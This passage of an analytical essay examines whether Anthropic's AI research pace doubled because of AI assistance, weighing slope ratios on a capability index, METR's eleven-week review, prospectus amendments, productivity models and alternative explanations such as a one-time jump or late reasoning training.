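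One unusual score can produce a range this wide. Mythos scored about 6 points higher than the earlier trend would have predicted from Opus 4.6, according to the scores that Anterola and colleagues read from the card's graph. Those 6 extra points give a slope ratio of 3.2 when spread over the 61 days between the two releases, but only 1.5 when spread over eight months.

Anthropic published all three results, which avoids searching for the most striking break date. But it introduced the test alongside Mythos, the model that stood out, and if Mythos's score prompted the test, that score can't also count as fresh evidence. Anthropic also recalculated the index as it would have stood at each earlier release, to check whether every new model looked like a break when it came out. This is a sensible way to look for past false alarms, but a handful of releases is too few to estimate the false-alarm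 rate reliably. Anthropic worried most about the choice of benchmarks, because few were hard enough to measure Mythos precisely.

Although most of the range was above 2, Anthropic decided that Mythos did not cross the threshold. It gave four reasons for not attributing a doubling to AI. According to interviews with the researchers involved, the identifiable gains came from human work done without much help from earlier models. The slope reflected the effect of the models that had helped build Mythos, not Mythos's own effect on its successors. Staff estimated that Mythos made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic calculated that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times that gain. Finally, several early claims that Mythos had made a major research contribution on its own had proved overstated on inspection.

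The first reason is the most important, and Anthropic admitted that it was also the one it could least substantiate in public. The second means that the slope can't show what the newest model will do, but it isn't evidence against a speed-up. This limitation became important in November. Anthropic said it held its conclusion with less confidence than for any earlier model.

### The August report

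The August risk report covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic as writing that its leading indicators pointed to a speed-up "by less than a factor of 2". Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, but believed that AI had been important in keeping the faster trend going. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic had become less confident that it had not met the threshold.

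*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used the private figures to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

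METR's suggestion is right. The estimated speed-up of 1.97 falls short of 2 by far less than the uncertainty in any of these estimates. If this estimate was as uncertain as METR's in November, there was about a 47% chance that the true figure exceeded 2. Anthropic suspected the estimate was too high, which would lower that chance, but not enough to rule out a doubling. Anthropic's 2024 policy required stronger safeguards unless the company could rule out that a threshold had been crossed. Under a rule like that, the August evidence would probably have been enough to require them.

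Anthropic also had an internal model called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes it as apparently more powerful than Mythos. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* reports that it was only 1.5 points ahead on the AECI. That is about one month of progress at the earlier pace, so in August there was no sign of a second jump like the one to Mythos Preview.

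Anthropic's published estimates then rose. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of 1.5 or more in the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, and about 1.7 in the card for a model from the smaller Haiku series. Anthropic had concluded that the earlier Claude Opus 5 did not cross its threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration".

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October, METR investigated the speed-up at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

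Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. But METR did get their scores and the date each became available to most Anthropic employees, so it could include these models in the trend.

| Analysis | Speed-up since October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
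| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The main analysis uses a baseline from March 2024 to October 2025. Its interval for the slope ratio excludes 1, which is good evidence that Anthropic sped up but doesn't establish a doubling. Treating the interval as a rough probability distribution gives about a 40% chance that the true ratio is above 2.

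The interval is also too narrow. Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. The wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing the assumed distribution of task difficulty, and its low end would mean hardly any speed-up. METR found that most of the alternative distributions fitted the data about equally well. The AECI has no natural unit, so the data can't show which version of the scale is right.

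METR gave two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4 across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress and make the 1.9 figure from its own models too high. Or other companies might tune their models more closely to the benchmarks, in which case 1.9 would be the more trustworthy figure.

METR therefore based its overall judgment on other evidence, including the material that Anthropic redacted. METR said that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". The METR team was not unanimous. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check, but argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive.

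### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, but called this figure substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation.

Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Both could be right, since new staff may also be able to run more experiments with AI's help.

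In informal polls, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them 12 times as productive at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. They are also of little use for judging the company's pace without an estimate of how productivity translates into progress.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through one such estimate. Suppose the growth rate of AI capability is $g_A + g_C$, where $g_A$ comes from better algorithms and $g_C$ from more training compute. To double the total while $g_C$ stays the same, algorithmic progress has to speed up by a factor of

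$$\frac{2(g_A+g_C)-g_C}{g_A} = 2 + \frac{g_C}{g_A}$$

This is 3 if the two sources contribute equally and 2.5 if compute contributes half as much as algorithms. Cotra allows a range of 2 to 3.

Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that this matters about as much as their labour, so algorithmic progress rises only with the square root of labour. Making that progress 2 to 3 times faster then takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's estimate to about 10 times as much.

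That is close to the 12-fold gain staff reported, but other estimates lead to different results. In the next table, progress is assumed to rise as a fixed power of productivity.

| Basis for the estimate | Productivity gain needed to double the pace | Speed-up implied by a 12-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Todd's figures for Mythos Preview | 6 times | 2.6 times |
| Cotra's model | 10 times | 2.1 times |
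| Anthropic's calculation in April | 40 times | 1.6 times |

So even if the polls were accurate, they would leave open whether AI had doubled Anthropic's pace.

### Three versions of a prospectus

Anthropic filed its first prospectus on 26 October, and Zinner compared it with the two amendments that followed. At first Anthropic warned investors that it might notice a significant speed-up only after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had happened before. It also said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold but had not designated any current model as exceeding it.

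METR published its two reports three days later. It agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of a catastrophe from the July models was low. But it thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold by 15 July. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

In the Mythos 5.2 card, dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it amended the prospectus again to say it had determined that the company met the threshold. It based this on its overall pace and the future models it expected, not on observations of current ones. It also removed the sentence about not having designated any model.

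As Zinner notes, the two statements are compatible, because the system card judges only Mythos 5.2, while the prospectus also takes in the progress Anthropic expects from later models. The second reason Anthropic gave in April also implies that they are compatible. Nobody can yet observe how much Mythos 5.2 will speed up work on its successors, so Anthropic can judge its own pace without attributing a doubling to that model.

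Anthropic didn't disclose what changed between 2 and 10 November. METR's reports came out that week, but Anthropic had warned investors before then, and had probably seen METR's main findings while deciding on the redactions. New internal results could also have prompted the decision, but the public record doesn't establish the cause.

Two days after the determination, Zinner had found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic promised in the Mythos 5.2 card to publish more soon about overall trends in acceleration. The later update by Kinniment and colleagues covers public models, so it can't confirm a trend that depends partly on unreleased ones.

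### A single jump at Mythos

Anthropic may instead have made one large jump with Mythos Preview and then continued at its old pace, and the slope ratio can't rule this out. On the AECI, Mythos was about 10 points above the old trend when measured from Opus 4.5. A jump of that size in April 2026 would bend the fitted line even if nothing else changed. The table shows the approximate result if the line bends in October 2025, the earlier pace is 16.4 points a year, and record-setting models arrive at even intervals.

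| Date of the measurement | Slope ratio from the jump alone |
|---|---|
| October 2026 | 1.7 |
| October 2027 | 1.4 |
| October 2028 | 1.3 |

The first figure matches the estimate of about 1.7 from the Haiku card. According to Mowshowitz, newer internal models then raised the estimate to 1.9, and their scores don't fit a one-time jump followed by a return to the old pace. METR also thought that these models made a lasting change more plausible. The models' positions on the graph are better evidence of such a change than the rise from 1.7 to 1.9, which is well within the margin of error.

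A jump combined with a smaller speed-up is harder to dismiss. In dprkay's redrawn graph, for example, the slope ratio is 1.63, which would mean that Anthropic has sped up but its pace hasn't doubled.

Public scores can't settle the matter. The record on Epoch AI's index in late 2026 was close to the trend that began in 2024, so it shows no clear sign of a new break for the industry as a whole. But the index leaves out the unreleased models, and a single company can speed up without setting an industry record. The slope ratio should become more informative with time, since it will fall if there was only a jump and stay near 2 if the pace has doubled permanently.

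### Reasoning training that reached Anthropic late

The blogger nostalgebraist has suggested another explanation, that the speed-up from reasoning training reached Anthropic later than OpenAI. Epoch AI's index shows an industry-wide break in April 2024, close to the start of METR's baseline. If Anthropic had not yet benefited from reasoning training, its baseline would be unusually slow, and catching up with its rivals would look like a new acceleration.

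Some of METR's findings support this view. METR noted that Anthropic's progress was relatively slow before late 2025, and suspected that factors other than AI were important when the speed-up began. The slope ratio also falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR includes other developers, as expected if part of the change was Anthropic catching up. Dividing 1.9 by 1.4 leaves a factor of about 1.36 that is specific to Anthropic, which is nearly half of the speed-up on a logarithmic scale.

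But if catching up were the whole explanation, the ratio for all developers should be close to 1. It is 1.4, which leaves a further speed-up to explain, although Anthropic's own models may have contributed to it. The dates don't fit well either, because Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, eight months before METR's break. The company could have scaled up that kind of training later, but the public scores don't show when.

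Comparing the slopes gives another rough check. Anthropic's AECI scores rose by 16.4 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the record on Epoch AI's index rose by 15.5 points a year after April 2024. If the two scales were equivalent, Anthropic would have at least matched the industry's pace. But Anthropic warns that the scales aren't directly comparable, and its 16.4-point figure includes the jump from ordinary models to a reasoning model.

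A more direct test would fit separate lines to Anthropic's reasoning and non-reasoning models, as Epoch AI did for the industry, but Anthropic has made too few record-setting models without reasoning for this to be reliable. Late adoption therefore remains a plausible explanation for how the speed-up began, but a weaker one for why it has continued. METR attributes the continuation mostly to AI, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons.

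Anthropic's threshold requires a plausible case that automated research caused a substantial part of the doubling. A late gain from reasoning training would raise the slope ratio without meeting that requirement.

### Whether Anthropic had already crossed the threshold

Cotra argued on 6 November, four days before Anthropic's decision, that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold. The argument was that Anthropic's progress had been about twice as fast for a year, and that AI was probably the main reason it was still so fast. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

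This is a reasonable reading of METR's conclusions, but it depends on the baseline. Anthropic's policy requires twice the fastest extended pace achieved without significant AI help. METR measured the speed-up against an average that includes Anthropic's slow stretch. If the fastest extended pace was 15% above that average, a slope ratio of 1.9 would fall to 1.65.

The other baseline in the policy is the pace Anthropic would expect today without significant help from AI. If AI accounts for 80% of the speed-up, the remaining 20% belongs in that baseline, and the ratio becomes

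$$\frac{1.9}{1 + 0.2 \times 0.9} \approx 1.6$$

On this simple reading, the slope ratio would have to reach about 2.7 for the pace to be double what Anthropic could expect without AI. But if good ideas are getting harder to find, progress without AI might have slowed, and the ratio would then be higher than 1.6. METR's public estimates therefore don't show that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by observation.

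Cotra's conclusion is easier to defend because the policy counts expectations. METR had found no obvious bottleneck to a further speed-up over the next year, and the observed pace was already close to double, so Anthropic could expect a doubling by forecasting only a small further increase. METR's more cautious view concerned 15 July, nearly four months earlier, so the two judgments are compatible.

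### A decision based on a forecast

Anthropic told investors that much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators. A model can change the pace of progress only by helping to build later models, and several of those must exist before a new slope is visible in their scores. In the running example, CUSUM took about five quarters to detect a doubling of the pace. In that time, the field would make as much progress as it would in two and a half years at the old pace.

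Allowing for expectations can shorten this delay, although it didn't make Anthropic's announcement especially early. If the pace changed in October 2025, as in METR's main analysis, the announcement came about 13 months later. Anthropic also admitted that it had noticed an earlier speed-up only afterwards, which is another reason not to wait for conclusive scores.

The disadvantage is that outsiders can't check the forecast, since the redacted evidence included forecasts of future models' results. Zinner points out that Anthropic didn't disclose which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. Forecasts of this kind have a mixed record. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration in 2026, and Anthropic calculated in April that a doubling would require a productivity gain of about 40-fold, far above anything its staff reported later.

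Anthropic didn't state an error rate in April, August or November, or give a probability that the pace had doubled or would double. Each new system card and report was another look at much the same growing set of scores, and Anthropic announced no correction for the repeated looks. The rough 40% chance calculated from METR's interval is not a substitute, because it leaves out the choice of scale, the policy's stricter baselines and the redacted evidence.

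A low probability could still justify the decision if a false alarm does little harm. With a 40% chance of a doubling, announcing one is worthwhile if a false alarm does less than two thirds as much harm as a late announcement. According to Zinner, Anthropic's plans at the threshold include keeping records of critical AI development, monitoring staff and AI systems for security threats, and testing its models more thoroughly for misaligned behaviour. These measures cost money, but they are useful even if the pace hasn't doubled. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold, so the decision did not immediately halt its work.

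The prospectus also changed Anthropic's incentives. Investors can sue a company for leaving important facts out of its prospectus, so late disclosure is riskier there than in a voluntary safety report. Investors may also welcome news that a company is improving its products twice as fast. Both are reasons to announce a doubling on weaker evidence than usual, although no public evidence shows that they influenced the decision.

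Anthropic could make its forecast testable by naming a measure, a size and a date. For example, it could predict that its slope ratio, measured from October 2025 on a fixed set of benchmarks, will be at least 2 in October 2027. A single jump at Mythos Preview would give a ratio of only about 1.4 by then.
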